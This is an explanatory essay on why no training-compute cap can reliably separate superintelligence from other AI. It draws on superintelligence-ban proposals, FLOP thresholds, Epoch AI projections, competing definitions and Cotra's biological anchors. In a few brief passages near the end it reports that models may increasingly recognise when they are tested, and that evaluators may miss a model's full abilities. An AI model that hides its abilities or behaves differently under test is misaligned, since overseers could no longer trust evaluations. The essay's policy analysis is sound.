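# Why the training compute needed for superintelligence cannot be pinned down

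## What a cap aimed only at superintelligence needs to know

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built one, but a growing number of scientists, campaigners and legislators want governments to ban anyone from trying. One way to enforce such a ban is a compute cap, a legal limit on training compute, which is the total amount of arithmetic used to produce a model.

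The narrowest cap on training compute would block superintelligence and leave developers free to build everything short of it, however capable. Its appeal is that society would give up only one kind of system. But the cap would have to be set at a number of arithmetic operations that is too small for superintelligence and large enough for everything else, and so far nobody can say what that number is.

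### The call for a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which the Center for AI Safety reprinted in *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures. Eight Nobel laureates signed, as did political figures who agree on little else, such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former US National Security Advisor.

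By September 2026 there were bills to ban superintelligence in both the United States and the United Kingdom, as Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence permanently, pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place, and direct the United States to seek international agreements to the same end, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. The bill is still in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and Sanders means to revive it when a new Congress convenes in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

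The sponsors' definition seems to have changed. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, covers any system that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. The version they unveiled on 23 September covers a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, as paraphrased in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A system that only matches human performance would fall under the summary's wording but perhaps not under the later one. Both versions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. All of these tests concern what a system can do, so an inspector can apply them only to a system that already exists.

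Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026 that an international ban is the only solution, because no technical method in sight would keep people in control of machines much smarter than they are. The most detailed plan is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues. All four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers consider superintelligence built with present methods a grave threat to human survival. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips, and restrict research that leads toward superintelligence.

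Their treaty, though, is meant to stop AI progress earlier than a superintelligence-only cap would, before anyone builds a system that could automate AI research. Its limit is low enough to forbid new training runs as large as those that produced some models already in use. A superintelligence-only cap would keep the treaty's mechanisms but raise the limit until it prohibited only superintelligence.

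### What regulators would count

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares the total FLOP of a training run to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's rating in FLOP per second then corresponds to the car's speed. Because the totals are so large, writers use powers of ten. The number 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and each factor of ten is one order of magnitude.

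In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer feeds the model a very large body of data, mostly text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts each next token, and after every batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make those predictions slightly better. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model using worked examples, human ratings and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks that can be scored and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. Training compute is the total computation used in both stages. A cap on training compute does not cover inference compute, which is the computation used to run the finished model, including any long reasoning it does before it answers.

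Lawmakers have already faced the question of which operations to count toward a compute threshold. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define the models it covered. Pistillo and colleagues record that the final text needed a separate threshold, 3 × 10²⁵, for developers who train such a model further.

Regulators are drawn to training compute mostly because its upper limit can be calculated before a run starts, from the number of chips, their speed and the planned length of the run. Tests can reveal a model's abilities only once the model exists, which for superintelligence may be too late. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 72 days, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second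 at the numerical precision Meta used, so 16,000 of them running at full speed for 72 days (6.2 million seconds) would perform about 10²⁶ operations. The actual run used 4 × 10²⁵, some 40 per cent of that limit, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another.

Pistillo and colleagues list further advantages. No one can train a model without compute, the amount used is objective, and an inspector can verify it afterwards. Because the largest runs cost millions of dollars and need specialised hardware, a limit placed high enough also does not affect universities and small companies.

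Miotti adds that the industry behind such runs is hard to hide. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. It works mostly from Nvidia's designs and uses lithography machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. The data centres use as much power as small cities, and satellites can photograph them. Even the Llama run, which was modest by later standards, needed 27 megawatts.

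Governments have already used compute thresholds, but to trigger reporting duties, tests and closer attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risks", and President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Pistillo and colleagues call compute an imprecise indicator of harm, and they recommend using a threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, with some mechanism for updating it. If such a threshold is somewhat wrong, regulators waste effort on harmless models or overlook a worrying one, and then they revise it. A cap aimed only at superintelligence would allow everything below the line without further scrutiny, so its success would depend entirely on setting the number correctly.

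### How large real runs are

Any figure for the training compute needed for superintelligence would have to be compared with published figures for existing models, all of which are estimates.

| Model | Developer and release | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, December 2024 | about 3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, January 2025 | about 4 × 10²⁴ |
| gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI, August 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁴ |
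| GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, July 2024 | about 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok-3 | xAI, February 2025 | above 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | xAI, July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ |

The figures for R1 and gpt-oss-120B come from Scher and colleagues, and those for GPT-4 and Llama come from Epoch AI. Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch AI's dataset with estimated training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the institute's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The values for DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 are rough, widely circulated outside estimates.

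R1 is V3 with additional post-training, which is why the two are so close together in the table. The table is not in chronological order. Scher and colleagues describe R1 and gpt-oss-120B as near the frontier of late 2025, yet each used a quarter or less of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-4 more than two years before gpt-oss-120B came out.

Less is publicly known about the training compute of the largest models. Of the 70 notable base models of 2023, Epoch AI had compute figures for only 44, and Scher and colleagues note that a lack of public data leaves only some models with confident estimates. There seem to be no reliable public estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026. An inspector with access to a developer's records could find out how much compute today's best abilities take, but outsiders cannot, so they lack a starting point for guessing how much greater abilities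 would take.

The other end of the scale is what developers could build if nobody stopped them. In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute, then growing about fourfold a year, could keep that pace until 2030. Its researchers considered four possible obstacles and estimated the largest run that each would allow:

- Electric power, from a network of American data centres: 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.
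- Chip production: 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰.
- Data: 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³².
- Latency, the unavoidable delay as signals pass through a large model step by step: 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³².

They expected power to run short first, and concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and about 400 times the estimate for Grok 4. They claimed only that such a run would be feasible, and carrying it out would require an investment of hundreds of billions of dollars.

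Epoch AI's work of May 2025 did not change this picture much. In its median scenario, compute grows 4.6-fold a year until 2030, or about 2,000-fold in five years. Multiplying a run slightly above 10²⁶ by that factor gives at least 2 × 10²⁹. Epoch AI lowered its investment assumptions after a check showed that all the projected runs together would need an unreasonable amount of power. In its conservative scenario, spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion, compared with $200 billion in the median scenario, and the largest runs are correspondingly smaller.

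### The objection in numbered steps

The case against a cap aimed only at superintelligence has five premises. It relies on the idea of a compute requirement, which is the least training compute that would produce superintelligence with the methods and data available at a given time.

1. The cap does its job only if it lies below the compute requirement and above the compute of every system that the law means to permit.
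2. Estimates of the requirement span many orders of magnitude.
3. The requirement falls over time, at a rate nobody knows in advance.
4. A new learning method could cut it suddenly.
5. If the cap is too high, governments may get no chance to correct it.

Therefore nobody can know of any particular number that it will do the job.

The conclusion is about what a government can know. Some number may well work, and a government might choose it by luck. The argument also doesn't apply to a cap so low that it forbids much of today's AI, because such a cap isn't aimed only at superintelligence.

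Advocates of a prohibition accept much of this. Scher and colleagues write that "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels". They also expect a model trained at their limit to grow more capable, perhaps much more, as algorithms and data improve, and they foresee extending their research restrictions to other ways of building AI. Miotti warns that within a few years superintelligence could require so few resources that monitoring becomes impossible. They all see these points as reasons to act soon, and Scher and colleagues also see them as reasons to set the limit conservatively. None of them claims to know a compute threshold that would separate superintelligence from other AI.

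A little notation makes the first premise exact. Let *C* be the cap, *P* the compute of the largest run that the law means to permit, and *R*(*t*) the compute requirement at time *t*. The cap works only if

*P* ≤ *C* < *R*(*t*)

at every moment while the law is in force. Negotiators can choose *P*, but they can only guess at *R*(*t*), and because it falls, the hardest test comes at the end of the law's life. Take invented numbers. If the requirement were 10²⁹ FLOP on the day of signing and fell tenfold every two years, a cap of 10²⁷ would start with a hundredfold margin and lose all of it in four years. A sudden improvement in method could use up the same margin in one step, without any warning from the trend.

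The spread of the estimates is a problem even on the day of signing. An error of three orders of magnitude is larger than the gap in training compute between Grok 4 and the run that Epoch AI thought feasible for 2030. A cap set within that gap could be far too high or needlessly strict.

A cap can also fail by being too low, at least for people who want to prevent only superintelligence. Epoch AI's median projection is about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A cap at 10²⁶ FLOP would block all of them, and if superintelligence requires much more compute than that, none of them would have been superintelligent.

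The premise about correction is the most contestable of the five. Regulators usually learn that a limit is too lax from the harm that follows, and then they tighten it. Here the harm would be the arrival of the system the law was meant to prevent, and Scher and colleagues argue that humanity could not recover from losing control of it. Someone who expects a first superintelligence to be containable, or expects models just below it to give clear warning, can reject the premise and treat the cap like any other safety limit, to be set roughly and adjusted with experience. For someone who shares the fears behind the prohibition, the first serious error may be impossible to correct, so the cap has to be right before anyone has seen the system it is meant to stop.

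## What "the compute needed for superintelligence" means

The compute requirement *R*(*t*) looks like a number that science could one day look up, like the melting point of iron. It is really a function of five things:

- *K*, the capability wanted, together with the test for it
- *A*, the algorithms, meaning the design of the model and the procedure that adjusts its weights
- *D*, the data available for training
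- *M*, the available methods of post-training
- *I*, the inference compute that the finished system may use

*R*(*K*, *A*, *D*, *M*, *I*) is the smallest number of FLOP that a training run using only algorithms *A*, data *D* and post-training methods *M* would need to produce a system that reaches capability level *K* while running on no more than *I* inference compute. If no training run would produce such a system, *R* is infinite. *R*(*t*) is the value of *R* when *A*, *D* and *M* are whatever exists at time *t*.

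Because the definition refers to the smallest run that would suffice, a new algorithm or dataset can lower the requirement but cannot raise it, since developers can still train the old way. Allowing more inference compute can also lower it, because longer reasoning can replace some training. The requirement would rise only if the target became harder or developers lost something, such as data that a court ordered them to delete.

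The compute requirement can differ between developers on the same day, because a company with a secret training method needs less than a rival without it. For a treaty that binds everyone, *A* therefore has to include every secret method in the world, and the negotiators don't know what those are. They would also have to agree on what to count as training compute. Pistillo and colleagues report no agreed standard for measuring it, with most estimates covering only the final pre-training run, while the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

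The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) depends on these inputs. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calls the upper threshold a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little for superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist before the agreement. The lower threshold is a gamble that 10²² FLOP is too little even with whatever people discover illicitly afterwards. Monitors would probably restrict developers to a list of older algorithms, in an attempt to hold *A* fixed by law.

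### Unknown, changing or undefined

A government might not know the number because nobody has found it yet. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication. According to Pistillo and colleagues, scores jumped well above chance once training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP. For that family of models and that test, the threshold had a definite value before anyone knew it, and OpenAI learned it by training the models.

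A number can also be correct when a government writes it down and wrong later. Research that Pistillo and colleagues cite suggests that, every nine months, improvements in language model algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget. At that rate, a capability that needed 10²⁵ FLOP in January 2024 would have needed a quarter as much by July 2025. More experiments would not solve this problem and might make it worse by uncovering better methods.

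In other cases there is no number to find because nobody has clearly defined the target. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that in September 2026 President Trump said he had directed his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. Under that usage, the term covers even a spam filter, which takes almost no compute to train. Campaigners for a ban mean something far more capable, but their definitions also differ from one another. Even someone who knew the outcome of every possible training run would have to choose a definition before giving the compute requirement.

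### Competing definitions of the target

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early and influential definition. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every area, including social skills and scientific creativity. His better-known later definition, which Wikipedia quotes, compares the system with "humans" rather than the best human brains.

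The Future of Life Institute's 2025 campaign defined superintelligence in two ways. The context note to its *Statement on Superintelligence* describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), requires only that a system outperform all humans on most cognitive tasks.

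In a statement published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI treated superintelligence as a matter of degree. It called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which can change as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow. The company gave no figure for how much smarter than people superintelligence could become. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

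| Definition | Compared with | Breadth | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | the best human brains | practically every field | "much smarter" |
| Future of Life Institute, context note | all humans | essentially all cognitive tasks | significant |
| Hardin, press release | all humans | most cognitive tasks | any |
| Sanders–Casar bill, as quoted by Common Dreams | humans | most domains | any |
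| OpenAI, November 2026 | people | not stated | to be limited, by an amount not stated |

The difference between "most" and "essentially all" could be very large in FLOP. AI systems are better at some cognitive tasks than others, and each task presumably has its own compute requirement. A system that must win at most tasks needs enough compute for the middling ones, while one that must win at essentially all of them needs enough for nearly the hardest. Those two amounts could, for example, differ by three orders of magnitude, even though both definitions came from the same campaign.

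The comparison with people is also unclear. "Humans" could mean a typical adult or the best specialist in each field, and "all humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together. The Sanders–Casar bill's other test, the power to destroy or disempower humanity, depends partly on how well people can defend themselves. Under OpenAI's wording, the target *K* may rise if people become more capable or more confident in their safeguards. The compute requirement can then rise too, even though no methods have been lost.

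### A million fast experts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one developer uses 10²⁹ FLOP to train a model that outperforms the best human expert in every field. Another uses 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model that is only as good as a competent expert in each field but thinks fifty times as fast as a person, and then runs a million copies of it. In a year, the copies would do as much thinking as 50 million experts, far more than the number of scientists working today.

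Bostrom's writing can support either answer to the question of whether the million copies are a superintelligence. In 1998 he allowed that a superintelligence could be an ensemble of networked computers, but he excluded companies and the scientific community. They are not intellects, he argued, and they are worse than a single brain at many things, such as holding a conversation in real time. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* is more accommodating. *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary written for an online reading group, lists the three forms he describes there:

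- A speed superintelligence does what a human can do, only faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system.
- A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice.

The million copies would be fast and might count as a collective superintelligence, but none would have a better idea than a good human expert could have.

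How much many copies of one model would achieve together is uncertain. The reading-group post points out that ten people searching the internet for one fact are only slightly faster than one, while a person running at ten times normal speed needs a tenth of the time. A commenter on the post claimed that important advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The commenter had not put his data online, so his figures are weak evidence. He blamed the fall on poor organisation, so even if he was right, copies of one model could avoid some of the problem, because they would start with identical knowledge and might share memories.

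The training compute needed for superintelligence is at most 10²⁷ FLOP if the million copies count as a superintelligence, but could be as high as 10²⁹ if they don't. A cap of 10²⁸ would block the model that outperforms every expert but allow the copies. A training cap doesn't limit the number of copies, because running them takes inference compute. If each copy ran on one H100 chip at 10¹⁵ operations per second, a million copies would perform about 3 × 10²⁸ operations in a year, about thirty times the compute used to train the copied model.

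The lower figure is safer for a government that fears losing control. A million tireless experts might overwhelm human institutions. They could also do AI research and find a way to train the stronger model with less than 10²⁸ FLOP. Bostrom expected each form of superintelligence to be able to produce the others eventually. But a cap low enough to stop the copies would also forbid a single expert-level model, which a superintelligence-only cap is supposed to permit.

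### The first run and the cheapest run

Published compute figures usually describe the training run in which a developer first reached some capability, or tried to. Later models often reach the same capability with much less compute. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, used about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute and can solve competition mathematics problems that GPT-4 could not.

The first developer to train a superintelligence has to use the methods of the day and does not know how much compute will be enough. Later developers know that it can be done, often know roughly how, and can train on the first model's outputs, which is called distillation. The first run therefore gives an upper bound on the compute needed at that time, usually a loose one.

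A cap on training compute has to rule out the smallest run that anyone could use to build superintelligence while the cap is in force. Setting it just below the run that a leading company would have chosen will fail if a smaller, more efficient run could also succeed. Developers would also have years to improve their methods on permitted models before anyone attempted such a run.

As long as the cap holds, nobody can distil a superintelligence or learn from a successful example, so the minimum compute needed to train one is probably higher than it would be after a first success. This advantage would disappear if one secret project, or one country outside the agreement, succeeded. Everyone else could then learn from its model, and a cap that had been low enough the day before might be too high.

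### What past runs prove

xAI's Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is not a superintelligence. That shows that 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP was too little with the algorithms, data and post-training that xAI used in 2025, divided between the stages of training as xAI divided it, and with the inference compute that Grok 4 had. If another developer repeated the run exactly, the result would be no more dangerous than Grok 4. The run says very little about what 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could produce with other methods.

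GPT-4 was weak at competition mathematics despite being trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but R1 later did well at it with less training compute. An observer in 2023 would therefore have been wrong to infer from GPT-4's weakness that such problems needed more compute than GPT-4 used.

Some of the missing ability may already have been present in GPT-4. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that GPT-4 could already make good use of step-by-step reasoning, and that this led OpenAI to train for it deliberately and so build its reasoning models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the shift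 to reasoning models, though a change in how the company splits text into tokens may have distorted the comparison.

There is also some doubt about what a model cannot do, because MIRI warns that evaluators often fail to draw out a model's full abilities. This hardly matters for the claim that Grok 4 is not superintelligent, but it would matter a great deal for a model close to superintelligence, because a government might take the model's apparent failure as evidence that the cap was safe.

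### Why approaching the requirement does not measure it

An obvious experiment would be to train larger and larger models and stop just short of superintelligence. Physicists have done something similar with nuclear fuel. The mass of uranium needed for a chain reaction depends on its purity, its shape and the material around it, much as the compute requirement depends on method. But physicists can count neutrons as they add fuel, and use the rising count to estimate the critical mass before they reach it.

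The closest measure AI developers have is log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next token. On OpenAI's main test set, it fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which value. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

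Some researchers argue that sudden jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that finer scoring would show steady improvement. If so, a careful approach might give some warning. Pistillo and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. Nobody has a finer score that measures how far a model is from superintelligence.

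Developers also change their methods between large runs, so the results do not form a single curve to extrapolate from. The tests may become less reliable as models improve. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when they are being tested, and expects the main ways of checking whether models' aims match their developers' to work less well.

Even with good tests, the first training run shown to have used enough compute would be the one that created a superintelligence.

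## Estimates from the human brain and from evolution

Nobody has trained a superintelligence, but two natural processes have produced human-level general intelligence. One is the two or three decades of learning that turn a child's brain into a capable adult's. The other is evolution, which took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nerve cells to a brain that can learn that way. Researchers have estimated how much computation each process involved and have used these estimates, called biological anchors, as guides to how much training compute an AI would need.

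To estimate a machine's training compute from the human brain or evolution, a forecaster has to guess how much better or worse engineers are than nature at turning computation into ability. Much of the disagreement is about that guess.

### How much a brain computes

Brains don't do floating-point arithmetic, so Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer to do every task a brain can do, given the right software. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has since become Coefficient Giving. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

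- Count what the brain's parts do. It has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. Allowing between one and a hundred operations per signal gives about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.
- Take a part of the brain that machines can already imitate to some degree, such as the retina, and scale up to the whole.
- Work out a ceiling from the brain's energy supply and Landauer's principle, which sets the least energy that erasing one bit of information can take.
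- Infer computation from how much information the brain's parts send one another. Carlsmith had not checked these estimates and gave them little space.

He trusted the estimate based on counting signals most. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10 per cent. He also warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on the compute required, that his own training is in philosophy, and that the way he found his experts may have favoured low figures.

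Carlsmith's numbers are amounts of compute that would probably be enough to match the brain, but less might do, because the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way. By his central figure, a single H100 chip already matches a brain for speed. The numbers exclude the compute needed to create the software, however. In machine learning that means training, which takes far more compute than running the trained model. ResNet-152, an image classifier, needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as much.

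### Thirty years of learning

The simplest way to estimate training compute from the brain is to multiply the compute needed to run a brain by the time a person spends growing up. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP, and Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second gives 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. The 16,000 chips Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 17 hours at full speed.

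Training GPT-4 took about 20 times the computation estimated for a human lifetime, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times, which exceeds even the top of the range for a lifetime. Yet neither model can learn an unfamiliar profession the way a young adult can.

One possible explanation is that the brain does far more computation than Carlsmith thought. At 10²¹ FLOP per second, a lifetime would total 10³⁰ FLOP, more than Epoch AI expected anyone to be able to use in one training run by 2030. But Carlsmith considered a rate that high unlikely.

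A more likely explanation is that models trained with present methods learn much less from each unit of experience than a child does. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about a hundred lifetimes to read, and the model was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. Children also seem to be born with some grasp of faces, objects and the structure of language. Evolution produced these abilities, and the lifetime total doesn't include the computation that took.

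These runs, like any past run, show only that the compute was too little for the methods their developers used. The human brain is an example of a method that works.

### Transformative AI as the target

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed attempt to turn such calculations into a forecast. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she estimated the minimum compute needed to train a "transformative" model with the algorithms and model designs of 2020, allowing developers a few years to put them to use. In the notation of the compute requirement, she fixed *A* at its 2020 value and estimated *R* for one particular *K*.

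Cotra's *K* is an economic effect. A transformative AI would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, at roughly 30 per cent a year instead of 3. She imagined that the model might either replace human workers across much of the economy or act as an automated scientist and engineer that quickly develops some other transformative technology. Either way, she expected that the model would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does.

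A competent system that was fast and cheap to copy could meet this standard without surpassing the best humans at anything. The million fast experts described earlier might qualify. A system that far exceeded the best humans at nearly everything would presumably transform the economy too, provided its owners could run enough of it. So superintelligence should take at least as much training compute as transformative AI built with the same methods. Biological anchors give no estimate of how much more, because evolution has never produced a superintelligence.

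### Six anchors, thirteen orders of magnitude

Cotra considered six anchors. For each, she estimated a probability distribution over the compute a developer would have needed in 2020, then weighted the anchor by her probability that it was the right guide.

| Anchor | What it borrows from biology | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | computation of one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
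| Neural network, short horizon | speed of the brain; feedback after about half a minute | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | speed of the brain; size of the human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | speed of the brain; feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | speed of the brain; feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | computation of all nervous systems since the first | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
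| None of these | more than the evolution anchor | no estimate | 10% |

For the lifetime anchor, she started from the same 10²⁴ FLOP and raised the median by three orders of magnitude, an amount she called somewhat arbitrary. She cited the huge amounts of data that models already needed, and comparisons between human inventions and their natural counterparts, which suggested that people are typically three to five orders of magnitude worse than nature at manufacturing things. She then raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP to account for what companies had already tried.

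The neural-network anchors carry 65 per cent of the weight. They take only the brain's speed from biology, and get the amount of training from the behaviour of existing AI models. Cotra multiplied three quantities:

training compute = *F* × *H* × *N*

*F* is the FLOP the model performs to do as much thinking as a person does in one second (a "subjective second"). *H* is the horizon, which Epoch AI's guide to the report describes as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the system has made it better or worse. *N* is the number of stretches of data of this length that training requires, and it grows with the model's number of parameters.

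She illustrated the formula with a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. It might need a brain between a bee's and a mouse's in size, with 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. People need hours to get good at a new game, so she set the horizon at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. Her scaling formula, 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8, then gives about 65 billion hour-long episodes. Multiplying the number of episodes by their length and the FLOP per second gives 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about what OpenAI later used for GPT-4. Training would have cost about $200 million at 2020 prices, which she thought explained why nobody had done it.

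For a transformative model she set *F* at around 10¹⁶, ten times her central figure for the brain, because she assumed that 2020 designs were somewhat less efficient than the brain. Judging from existing networks, a model of that speed would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses and more than a thousand times as many as GPT-3.

The horizon was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. A model that learns by predicting the next word gets feedback at once, and she thought such training could automate a good deal of customer service, routine coding and office work. But if the ability that matters is learning a complicated new skill over several months, a developer might have to let two models learn for months of subjective time to find out which does it better. Natural selection worked on a similar timescale, with generations of months or years. Cotra thought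 any horizon from one second to several years was plausible. Because the compute estimate is proportional to the horizon, a horizon a thousand times longer makes the estimate a thousand times larger.

She listed several ways developers might shorten it. People could reward behaviour they expect to bring benefits later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing her teeth. A long decision might break down into short steps of reasoning that a model could learn one at a time. Skills learned on short problems might also carry over to long ones.

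The genome anchor assumes that evolution searched through compact genomes, which then grew into large brains. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, so Cotra gave the model about 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters but kept the brain's speed and a horizon of a year or more. She was sceptical because the mouse genome is about the same size. By the same reasoning, a model that learned video games like a person should also have cost only a few million dollars to train, but researchers had tried to build such models and failed.

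For evolution, Cotra multiplied the time since the first nervous systems, about 10¹⁶ seconds, by the computation all animals performed at a typical moment. Tiny creatures account for most of that computation. She assumed a population of about 10²¹ animals, each computing roughly as much as a nematode worm at 10⁴ FLOP per second, which gives 10²⁵ FLOP per second and a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP. She expected engineers to need less computation, because natural populations were far larger than the search required and chance often decided which animals survived. She did not lower the estimate, partly to make up for things she had not counted.

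### Combining the anchors

Before combining the six distributions, Cotra adjusted them for what companies had already tried. The largest training run of 2019, for DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, used about 10²³ FLOP. She reasoned that if a run that small could have produced a transformative model, some company would have built one or at least be making a great deal of money. She therefore set the probability of any requirement below 10²³ FLOP to zero and reduced the probabilities between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with smaller reductions at higher values. This removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's probability, 10 per cent of the short-horizon anchor's, and very little from the others.

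She then multiplied each distribution by its weight and added the results. The three anchors with the lowest medians have 35 per cent of the weight and the medium-horizon anchor has another 30, so the median of the combined distribution falls somewhere near the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. That is tens of millions of times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. The combined distribution has long tails in both directions because its parts are wide and far apart.

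The weights are judgements, which Cotra called "dependent on intuitive priors". She put the chance that the long-horizon anchor or something needing less compute would work at 80 per cent, but thought someone could reasonably put it at one in three.

To estimate when transformative AI would arrive, she combined the distribution with forecasts of chip prices, spending and software progress. She got a 10 per cent chance by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100, as the blogger Scott Alexander reports in *Biological Anchors* (2022). Inputs she considered conservative moved the median to 2090, and aggressive ones moved it to 2040.

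### Does biology constrain machines?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The essay is a set of imaginary conversations that begins in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who forecast human-level AI for about 2010 by estimating when computers would be as fast as brains.

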